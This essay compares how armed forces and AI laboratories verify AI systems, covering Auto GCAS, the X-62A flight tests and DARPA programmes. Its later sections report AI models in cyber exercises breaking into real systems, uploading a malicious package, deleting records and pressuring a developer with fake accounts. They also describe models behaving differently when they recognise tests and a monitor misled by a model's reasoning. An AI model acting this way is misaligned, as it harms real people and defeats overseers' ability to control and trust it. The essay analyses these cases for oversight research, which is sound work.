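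Civil aviation uses a similar design. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

### A worked example: avoiding the ground

American F-16s have carried Auto GCAS, a run-time assurance system designed to prevent ground collisions, since autumn 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

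A simplified calculation shows when such a system has to act. Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 150 metres per second. Auto GCAS pulls up at 5 g, and gravity takes away 1 g of that, so the descent slows by 4 g, or 39.2 m/s². The height lost before the aircraft stops sinking is:

v² / 2a = 150² / (2 × 39.2) ≈ 287 m

If the system takes half a second to react, the aircraft drops another 75 metres. Engineers might add a margin of 100 metres for errors in the altitude reading and the terrain map. The backup must then take over at about 462 metres. The height rises steeply with the rate of descent:

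| Sink rate | Lost in the pull-up | Lost in the half-second delay | Margin | Switching height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 32 m | 25 m | 100 m | 157 m |
| 100 m/s | 128 m | 50 m | 100 m | 278 m |
| 150 m/s | 287 m | 75 m | 100 m | 462 m |
| 200 m/s | 510 m | 100 m | 100 m | 710 m |

Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the AI keeps diving at 150 m/s. At 470 metres the aircraft is still high enough, but by the next check it would be at 455 metres, which is too low. The monitor therefore switches to the recovery manoeuvre at 470 metres, and the aircraft levels out 108 metres above the ground. The example assumes flat ground and treats the pull as acting straight upwards, which overstates the braking in a steep dive. Auto GCAS compares the predicted recovery path with a digital terrain map.

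This calculation does not involve the AI, so engineers could replace the AI every month without verifying the safeguard again, as long as the aircraft and its limits stayed the same. For this one hazard, that largely solves the problem of models changing faster than testers can fly them. The safeguard does not ensure that the AI can do its job, since an AI that dived at the ground on every flight would survive each one without completing a mission.

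The calculation also depends on its inputs. If damage limits the aircraft to a 3 g pull, the pull-up alone takes 574 metres, and a switch at 462 metres comes too late. Limits can conflict, for example when the only way to miss a mountain leads into a no-fly zone.

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions because pilots can turn the system off, and one of them indicated that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. If an AI were flying, engineers would presumably remove that option so that the AI couldn't disable the safeguard.

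Newer designs intervene more gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, using a weight between 0, which leaves the pilot's command unchanged, and 1, which replaces it. The researchers tested the system in 14 scenarios over five flights on a modified F-16. A human pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on g-force, altitude and position, and the system enforced the limits every time. The flights did not test how the system handles an AI's commands, but there is good reason to expect similar results because the method requires no assumption about who or what sends the commands.

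### Why the method cannot prevent attacks on civilians

To prevent ground collisions, engineers can write the limit as a number that must not fall below zero: the aircraft's altitude minus its switching height. The aircraft measures its altitude and sink rate, and the system can use physics to predict its motion over the next few seconds. Another monitor that blocks any attack on civilians would be harder to specify.

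Nobody can write such a formula for "do not attack civilians", because no sensor measures whether a person is a civilian. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a police officer or a farmer guarding sheep. A fighter who has just surrendered may look the same on a thermal camera as he did a minute earlier, but the law now forbids attacking him. Even when the target is clearly military, the commander has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and the two have no common unit.

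The method works because the monitor that overrules the AI is simple enough to verify. A second image recogniser used as the monitor would not be, because it would also be learned software, and it might miss the same things as the first. It might still be a useful second opinion if it made different mistakes.

Engineers can instead enforce measurable limits as substitutes for requirements that are hard to measure. A monitor could block any weapon release within 500 metres of a listed hospital, outside a ten-kilometre square or after half an hour. These resemble the limits on time and area in Directive 3000.09. The hospital rule covers only listed sites, so it does not protect a clinic that opened too recently to be listed. Holding fire is usually a safe backup for a drone hunting tanks, but a ship under missile attack may sink if its guns hold fire.

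### AI agents in a fighter aircraft

The best-known flight tests of military AI use the X-62A, the modified F-16 on which Singletary and colleagues also flew their system. AI agents piloted the aircraft in 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*.

In 2023 the agents flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A had a switch to disengage the AI but never had to use it during the dogfights.

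The flights showed that a learned controller can manoeuvre hard near a piloted aircraft without its safety pilots having to step in. This was a real achievement because the risk had previously kept machine learning out of such systems. But the flights are weak evidence of how reliable the agents were. Even if one unchanged program had completed 21 flawless flights, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it was at least about 87 percent reliable. This software changed by an average of more than 4,700 lines per flight, so the flights were not repeated trials of the same program.

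Kohler does not report who won the dogfights. The Pentagon had not answered a question about the agents when DefenseScoop (2024) published its article. The dogfights did not test whether an AI can tell a friend from an enemy, because everyone knew which aircraft was the opponent.

The safeguards protect the crew and also speed up development. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, credited the X-62A's "safety trip system" with letting the team update an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. By May 2024, the aircraft had made about two dozen more flights like the first dogfight, according to KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic*. FlightGlobal reported that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, went along on one flight on 3 May that year, and that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

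The tests in 2026 gave the AI more to do:

- *Evading missiles*: in February Lockheed Martin announced that its AI agent had flown the X-62A through missile-evasion manoeuvres, according to Army Recognition.
- *Using a real sensor*: in April AI agents used live infrared data to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights, as described by D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*.
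- *Obeying limits*: that month the test school also tried an agent from an outside supplier, along with safety rules meant to stop an AI from breaking limits set by its users. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not report how often the rules had to intervene.
- *Flying a standard F-16*: in July DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced that an AI agent was flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The pilot can switch between human and AI control.

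DARPA acknowledges that "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI will perform well and deserve trust in the confusion of war. It plans to use these F-16s to test several agents at once.

### Combat aircraft without a safety pilot

The Air Force is testing uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Anduril's YFQ-44A first flew in October 2025, and the company emphasised that it flew semi-autonomously (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). A year later, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the air (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). The Air Force planned to use its drones in Emerald Flag, their first large exercise (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*).

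In the most recent test, General Atomics' rival aircraft, the YFQ-42A, fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. The target was digital, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The shot therefore tested releasing a missile from the internal weapons bay, not recognising a real aircraft.

If an AI agent flying the X-62A does something dangerous, a person in the cockpit can switch it off. On an uncrewed aircraft, someone has to notice the problem from a distance and send a command over a link that an enemy may be jamming. Built-in safeguards against collisions and boundary violations therefore matter much more there. Nobody had to switch off the agent during the X-62A's dogfights, but that does not show that the safeguards are good enough for an uncrewed aircraft.

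### In the Moment: matching trusted medics

DARPA also funds research on questions that physical limits cannot settle. Its In the Moment programme studies battlefield triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first. Turek's *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* describes an "alignment score" that measures how closely an algorithm matches trusted humans. This is narrower than what AI companies usually mean by alignment when they test whether a model pursues its developers' aims.

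As DARPA (2022) explained the method, researchers build the score in stages:

1. They identify attributes that shape experts' decisions, such as how much weight a medic gives to the most urgent case.
2. They write difficult scenarios and record what trusted experts choose.
3. They use the choices to work out how the attributes vary among the experts.
4. They give the algorithm the same scenarios and compare its responses with the experts' range.

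In *Building AI That Humans Can Trust*, the contractor Kitware describes using a language model to rate each option on chosen attributes. An algorithm can then pick the option that best fits a particular person's profile.

Suppose there are ten scenarios, each with one evacuation seat and two casualties, one in more urgent need and the other more likely to survive. A trusted medic chooses the urgent casualty in seven of them, so the medic's value for prioritizing urgency is 0.7. An algorithm that does so in six has a value of 0.6. A simple similarity score would be 1 minus the difference, or 0.9. Real scoring would have to cover several attributes and a group of medics.

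A high score can also hide disagreement in individual scenarios. In this example, an algorithm that chose the urgent casualty in any seven scenarios would get a perfect 1.0, even if it disagreed with the medic in six of the ten. Researchers could score each scenario separately, but then they would penalise an algorithm for disagreeing where good medics also disagree with each other.

A high score does not show that the algorithm is competent. DARPA (2025) states that the programme concerns hard decisions on which experts disagree. An algorithm could share a medic's priorities exactly and still misjudge who is bleeding fastest. The medics may also share a mistake, which the algorithm would copy. A good match with ten casualties in daylight may not hold with two hundred at night, and is even less likely to hold for choosing targets.

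Turek defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. That willingness is measurable, but automation bias can make people too willing, so armed forces would also need to check the algorithm's error rate.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that in the first phase its algorithms matched human decision-makers on several attributes and did better than baseline models. Kitware built the algorithms, so results from a separate evaluator would be more convincing. The programme has its own evaluation team, whose slides, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues), describe the goal as AI "beyond competence". In September 2025, three and a half years after explaining the method, DARPA wrote, "We need to understand what to align to," and was still looking for better ways to characterise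 people.

### ASIMOV: scoring ethical difficulty

According to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the ASIMOV programme is meant to measure both the ethical difficulty of a possible use of autonomy and the readiness of a system to perform in it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* notes that the programme develops benchmarks but no autonomous systems.

A difficulty score would make success rates easier to compare. If one drone decides correctly in 95 percent of scenarios with a lone tank in the desert, and another in 85 percent of scenarios with a tank parked beside a clinic, the second drone may well be better. But somebody has to decide how much harder the clinic scenarios are and which decisions count as correct, and competent officers will disagree about both.

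Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares the planned framework to technology readiness levels, a scale from the 1970s that describes how mature a technology is. Engineers can largely check those levels, for example by testing whether a prototype works outside the laboratory. An ethical readiness level would depend much more on judgment, and a busy commander might treat a high one as permission to attack.

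DARPA invited proposals in January 2024 and announced seven contracts that December (DARPA, 2024). Keller says the programme lasts 24 months. If that period began with the contracts, the work should be ending about now, but it is unclear whether any real system has received a score.

### SABER: attacking battlefield AI

SABER is building a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Researchers have already demonstrated data poisoning, evasion with printed patches and model theft. According to DARPA, they have mostly done so in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, so the operational security risks "remain largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says that nobody has a well-developed way to assess AI systems already in service (DARPA). The Pentagon's test manual already calls for poisoning and evasion attacks, apparently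 before the tools to carry out such tests are ready.

The systems under test include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (which measures distance with a laser) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders to consider effects on multiple sensors. A patch that hides a ditch from the camera achieves little if the lidar still detects the ditch.

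The agency will also vary how much the attackers know about each system. Guarding the model is a reasonable defence against attacks that require a copy of it. An attack that works for someone who has only seen the vehicle drive past is a much more serious problem for the army, because guarding the model would not prevent it.

SABER is meant to assess the operational effect of an attack, such as whether the vehicle still reaches its destination, as well as the drop in a model's accuracy. Commanders need to know the operational effect. If the red team fails to break a system, the system may still be insecure, because an enemy may have more time or a better idea. Work was still at an early stage in February 2026, when BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract to develop attack tools and techniques, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial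 intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

### AI Quantified: looking for guarantees

AI Quantified, the most ambitious of the four programmes, aims to guarantee mathematically what a generative AI model can do and when it will do it. DARPA compares current evaluations to quizzes and sees no reason to assume that a model would give the same answer to a slightly reworded question.

GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* describes three levels of ambition for the programme: specific problems, classes of problems and "natural" classes of problems. For a translation model, these might be one particular sentence, all sentences built on the same pattern, and the messages that soldiers actually send. Some teams develop the theory, and others check it on open-source models.

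The programme has not yet achieved these guarantees. In a conference talk reviewing the first year, its manager wrote that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment" (Shafto, in *Combining theory and benchmarks*). The work has produced some practical tools. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* describes software that generates new test questions, including deliberately difficult ones from outside a model's usual subjects.

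In the ground-collision example, engineers could calculate a safe height because they know the equations for a falling aircraft. Nobody has comparable equations for how a language model's answers change with the wording of a question. The programme is testing whether researchers can find something similar. Even if they do, a guarantee will hold only under stated assumptions, for example that incoming messages resemble those the researchers studied.

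## Military and civilian verification compared

Neither armed forces nor AI laboratories can guarantee how a language model will behave in use. The laboratories have developed tests for problems that military rules seldom mention, such as a model that deceives its users or sabotages its own work. Armed forces have firmer rules about who judges a test and who accepts the remaining risk. Most of the military practices below are American, but Britain also uses named approvers.

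| Question | Armed forces | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the results? | For major US weapons, a Director whom the law keeps independent of the programme | The laboratory, plus outside evaluators it chooses to admit |
| Who plays the opponent? | Troops who adapt, jam signals and set out decoys | Red teams and automated auditors that try to provoke bad behaviour |
| What is the system for? | A defined use | Almost any task, apart from prohibited uses |
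| How do engineers rank risks? | By the severity of an accident and how much control the software has | By describing possible paths to harm, then giving an overall rating such as "low" |
| Who approves its release or use? | Named officials | The company, under its own policy |
| Is there a legal review? | Yes, for weapons | Nothing comparable to a weapons review |
| Do testers look for deception and sabotage? | Apparently no published requirement | Yes |
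| Do they check whether a model recognises a test? | Apparently no published requirement | Yes |
| Do they read its internal activity? | They may obtain the model's parameters, but apparently no rule tells them to interpret these | Yes, with imperfect methods |
| What can the public see? | Little about individual systems | System cards and some incident reports |

### How laboratories check their models

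When a laboratory releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card describing the tests it ran before release. Anthropic's June 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version for a small number of trusted partners that lacks some of the safeguards. The company rated the overall alignment risk as low.

Anthropic (2026) published a separate risk report in April on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The report describes specific pathways to harm and then presents evidence, including how people use the model and what might have made it misaligned. Military safety engineers also ask how an accident could happen, but they mostly start from a hazard, such as a munition hitting a bus, while Anthropic starts from what a misaligned model might do.

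In a sabotage test, researchers give a model some work, such as safety research, and an opportunity to undermine it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously attempted sabotage. However, Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of the older Opus 4.6, presumably in scenarios where the sabotage had already begun. The institute warned that the models might have behaved differently because they recognised the test.

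Laboratories also watch models outside formal tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use and runs auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. Researchers can also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, to look for signs of what its answers leave out.

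Outside evaluators do some of the verification. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a report on the model's capabilities from METR, an American research organisation. The UK government says AISI tests leading systems before and after deployment.

Under this arrangement, a laboratory can stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes. The Pentagon cannot lawfully exclude its Director of testing from a major weapons programme, although it has cut the Director's staff. Legal independence doesn't guarantee good access. After the test incidents of 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to a wide range of transcripts and let employees share confidential information with METR's investigators, initially for eight weeks, with any extension requiring both sides to agree. That is probably more access than many military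 testers get from a supplier, but METR has it by contract and only for one investigation.

### Are militaries developing alignment requirements of their own?

The argument that they are has four premises:

1. Armed forces require AI systems to act as authorised people intend.
2. This is a requirement for alignment, and not only for reliability.
3. Civilian developers and regulators have no equivalent.
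4. Armed forces can check whether a system meets it.

American policy supports the premise about authorised people. The June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, calls for steerable and controllable systems that respect the chain of command. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons ties the use of these weapons to the commander's intentions.

Whether this amounts to alignment depends on the system. A missile is unreliable if it hits the wrong ship because its seeker confuses two outlines. A planning agent is misaligned if it disobeys an order and takes another brigade's fuel because its plan would otherwise fail. Military rules prohibit both results but do not generally require engineers to determine which kind of failure occurred. Training the seeker on more pictures of ships might fix the missile, while the agent may need a different kind of training.

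Civilian fields have equivalents for most military verification methods. Civil aviation engineers also do more work on software whose failure would be more severe, and an outside regulator certifies the aircraft. Nuclear plants need a licence from a regulator, and in the United States mock attackers test their guards. AI laboratories also set requirements for conduct. For example, Anthropic asks Claude in its written principles to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

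Some military requirements have no close civilian counterpart. A weapons review applies the law of war, and few civilian products face an opponent who studies them for years to defeat them. NSPM-11 also requires that a supplier be unable to disable a model that troops depend on, which goes well beyond an ordinary customer's concern about service.

The premise about checking has the least support. NSPM-11 contains no test for steerability, and DARPA's work on matching trusted medics and on mathematical guarantees is still research. Armed forces therefore have some distinctive requirements for obedience, but they verify systems mainly with the same safety engineering as other industries. That engineering has a much longer record than any test for deception.

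### The causes of failure that doctrine lists

A second objection to the idea of distinctive military alignment concerns what the rules treat as a failure. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, as quoted by DefenceTalk, lists causes of failure that include human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, cyberattacks, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The list does not mention a model that understands its limits and works around them. Similarly, "AI incident response" in the White House's NSPM-11 deals with degraded performance and lost or leaked data, including from malfunctions and attacks.

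In fairness to the Pentagon, its list is open-ended, and an unintended engagement counts as such whatever the cause. The listed causes are probably enough for a missile seeker, which has no plans to conceal. The omission matters for AI agents, because investigators who look only for faults and enemy action may miss an agent that is working at full capability towards a goal its commander would reject.

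### Real attacks during simulated exercises

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

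- *Claude Mythos 5* uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- *Claude Opus 4.7* recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
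- *An internal research model* tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. It stopped when it realised the mistake, though it continued the attack in most reruns.
- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it considered them closer to operational failures. It changed its view after a longer investigation, in which researchers read the models' written reasoning, questioned them about their actions and examined their internal activity. The researchers also restarted the Mythos 5 run from chosen points and edited the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

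Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that models pursue aims of their own, and much better evidence that they pursue assigned aims past the limits their operators intended. A commander would recognise this problem from human subordinates, but it fits poorly into a list of malfunctions, operator errors and enemy actions.

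Ordinary military practice might still have prevented the damage. A range officer confirms that live weapons cannot reach anyone outside the range, and a similar check on the network would have found the open connection. A well-defined use should also have specified which systems the model could attack, but none of the instructions did. Anthropic's response included *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and monitors that halt a run if a model probes the boundary of its test environment.

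A safe range would not have corrected the model's behaviour, however, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed such severe misalignment. Anthropic later built a simulation of the exercise in which the solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

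Anthropic's offline monitor, an AI system that reviews a model's work afterwards, also performed badly. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning but left the actions and other messages, it flagged about half. A reviewer at a military headquarters might make the same mistake by reading an agent's explanation before looking at what the agent did.

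Training appears to be part of the cause. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on some impossible tasks and rewarded it for accepting legitimate obstacles. Employees found a version without that training more usable, so the company released that one, a choice it now considers a mistake. A defence ministry that judges AI tools mainly by how much people use them could easily make the same choice.

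In a separate incident at the British institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In this case, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one run in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

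Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations around 1 October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

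### What test awareness does to a field trial

UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a figure of about 29 percent for Mythos Preview, but from different tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models are catching up.

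A field trial gives useful figures only if the system behaves in the trial as it would in war. Suppose an AI agent exceeds its orders in 10 percent of real missions but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share t of the trials, its chance of passing n trials in a row is:

(1 − 0.1 × (1 − t))ⁿ

Testers who want to show 90 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence normally need 29 trials without a failure. Recognition changes the result:

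| Trials the agent recognises | Chance that it passes 29 trials | Trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 29 |
| 50% | 23% | 59 |
| 80% | 56% | 149 |
| 96% | 89% | 748 |
| All | 100% | No number is enough |

This is a worst case, because a model may consider that it is in a test and still behave exactly as before. The institute's 96 percent therefore cannot simply be put into the formula. The testers also wouldn't know t, so they could not calculate how many extra trials they needed.

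The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.
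- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57 to 53. The author calls the work very tentative.
- Anthropic used interpretability tools to review audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 43 percent, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

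It matters a great deal to an army whether an agent behaves better or worse when it recognises a trial. If it behaves better, the trial will overstate its reliability. But in Anthropic's simulated exercise, models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning treated the environment, or the people in it, as fake. An agent like that may behave worse in a trial than in war. The more serious danger is that it mistakes a war for an exercise and treats real people as part of the scenario. Anthropic suspects that training largely in simulations may bias its models towards concluding that a situation is fake, and a military agent would probably train in simulations too.

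Military exercises contain many clues that they are not real operations. Armed forces label exercise messages so that nobody mistakes a drill for a real order, and a language model can read the label. Testers could remove it from the agent's copy and leave it on everyone else's, but the agent might still detect the exercise from fictional country names or a weekend pause in the simulated fighting. A conventional image recogniser doesn't reason about why someone is showing it a picture. It may rely on the look of a test range, which is a familiar problem caused by unrepresentative images.

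UK AISI built a simulated workplace for coding agents that was realistic enough to substantially reduce how often models considered that they might be in a test. Testers can also run each scenario twice, with and without clues that it is a test, and treat any difference between the runs as a finding. Alternatively, an army could give the agent real peacetime messages and record its proposals without acting on them. That would remove most clues at first, but an agent that works for weeks might notice that nobody acts on its proposals.

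The Institute for Security and Technology argues that pre-deployment tests should no longer be the main means of control, and prefers staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. The Pentagon already has part of this approach, since its directive on autonomous weapons makes the Director of testing responsible for standards for collecting data after systems are fielded. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

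### Military demands for tests of deception or loss of control

No published military rule from 2025 or 2026 appears to require testing AI systems for deception, sabotage or awareness of being tested, though classified rules may go further. The Chinese army newspaper has warned about sycophancy, a related problem, but in an article rather than a test standard.

The closest American text is a Senate bill by Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report past evasions of safeguards, "unprompted autonomous actions" and other worrying behaviour. They would have seven days to report a new problem after finding it material, and would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.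 The bill would give the Pentagon much of what laboratories learn from their own tests, but it would only require companies to report, so a company that never looked for deception might have none to report.

Governments and laboratories test models together, mostly for security. NSPM-11 provides for joint red-team exercises with willing companies as part of efforts to protect advanced models from theft and attack. A separate order of June 2026 asks companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The Pentagon helps develop this voluntary scheme, and a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities determines which models it covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, towards protection against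 outside threats. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August, after the first incidents became public, the White House was also working with companies on secret safety measures.

The two kinds of testing would not be hard to combine. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. An army could give a planning agent a similar problem, such as supplying three battalions when it has enough fuel for only two and its software can access another brigade's fuel. The agent would pass if it reported the shortage and left the other brigade's fuel alone. Testers could label half of the trials as exercises and leave the rest unlabelled, while a separate team sent false messages claiming that the other brigade had agreed to share its fuel. The results would cover only one kind of temptation, but they would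 give the official who approves the agent some evidence of how it behaves when it cannot complete its task without disobeying orders.
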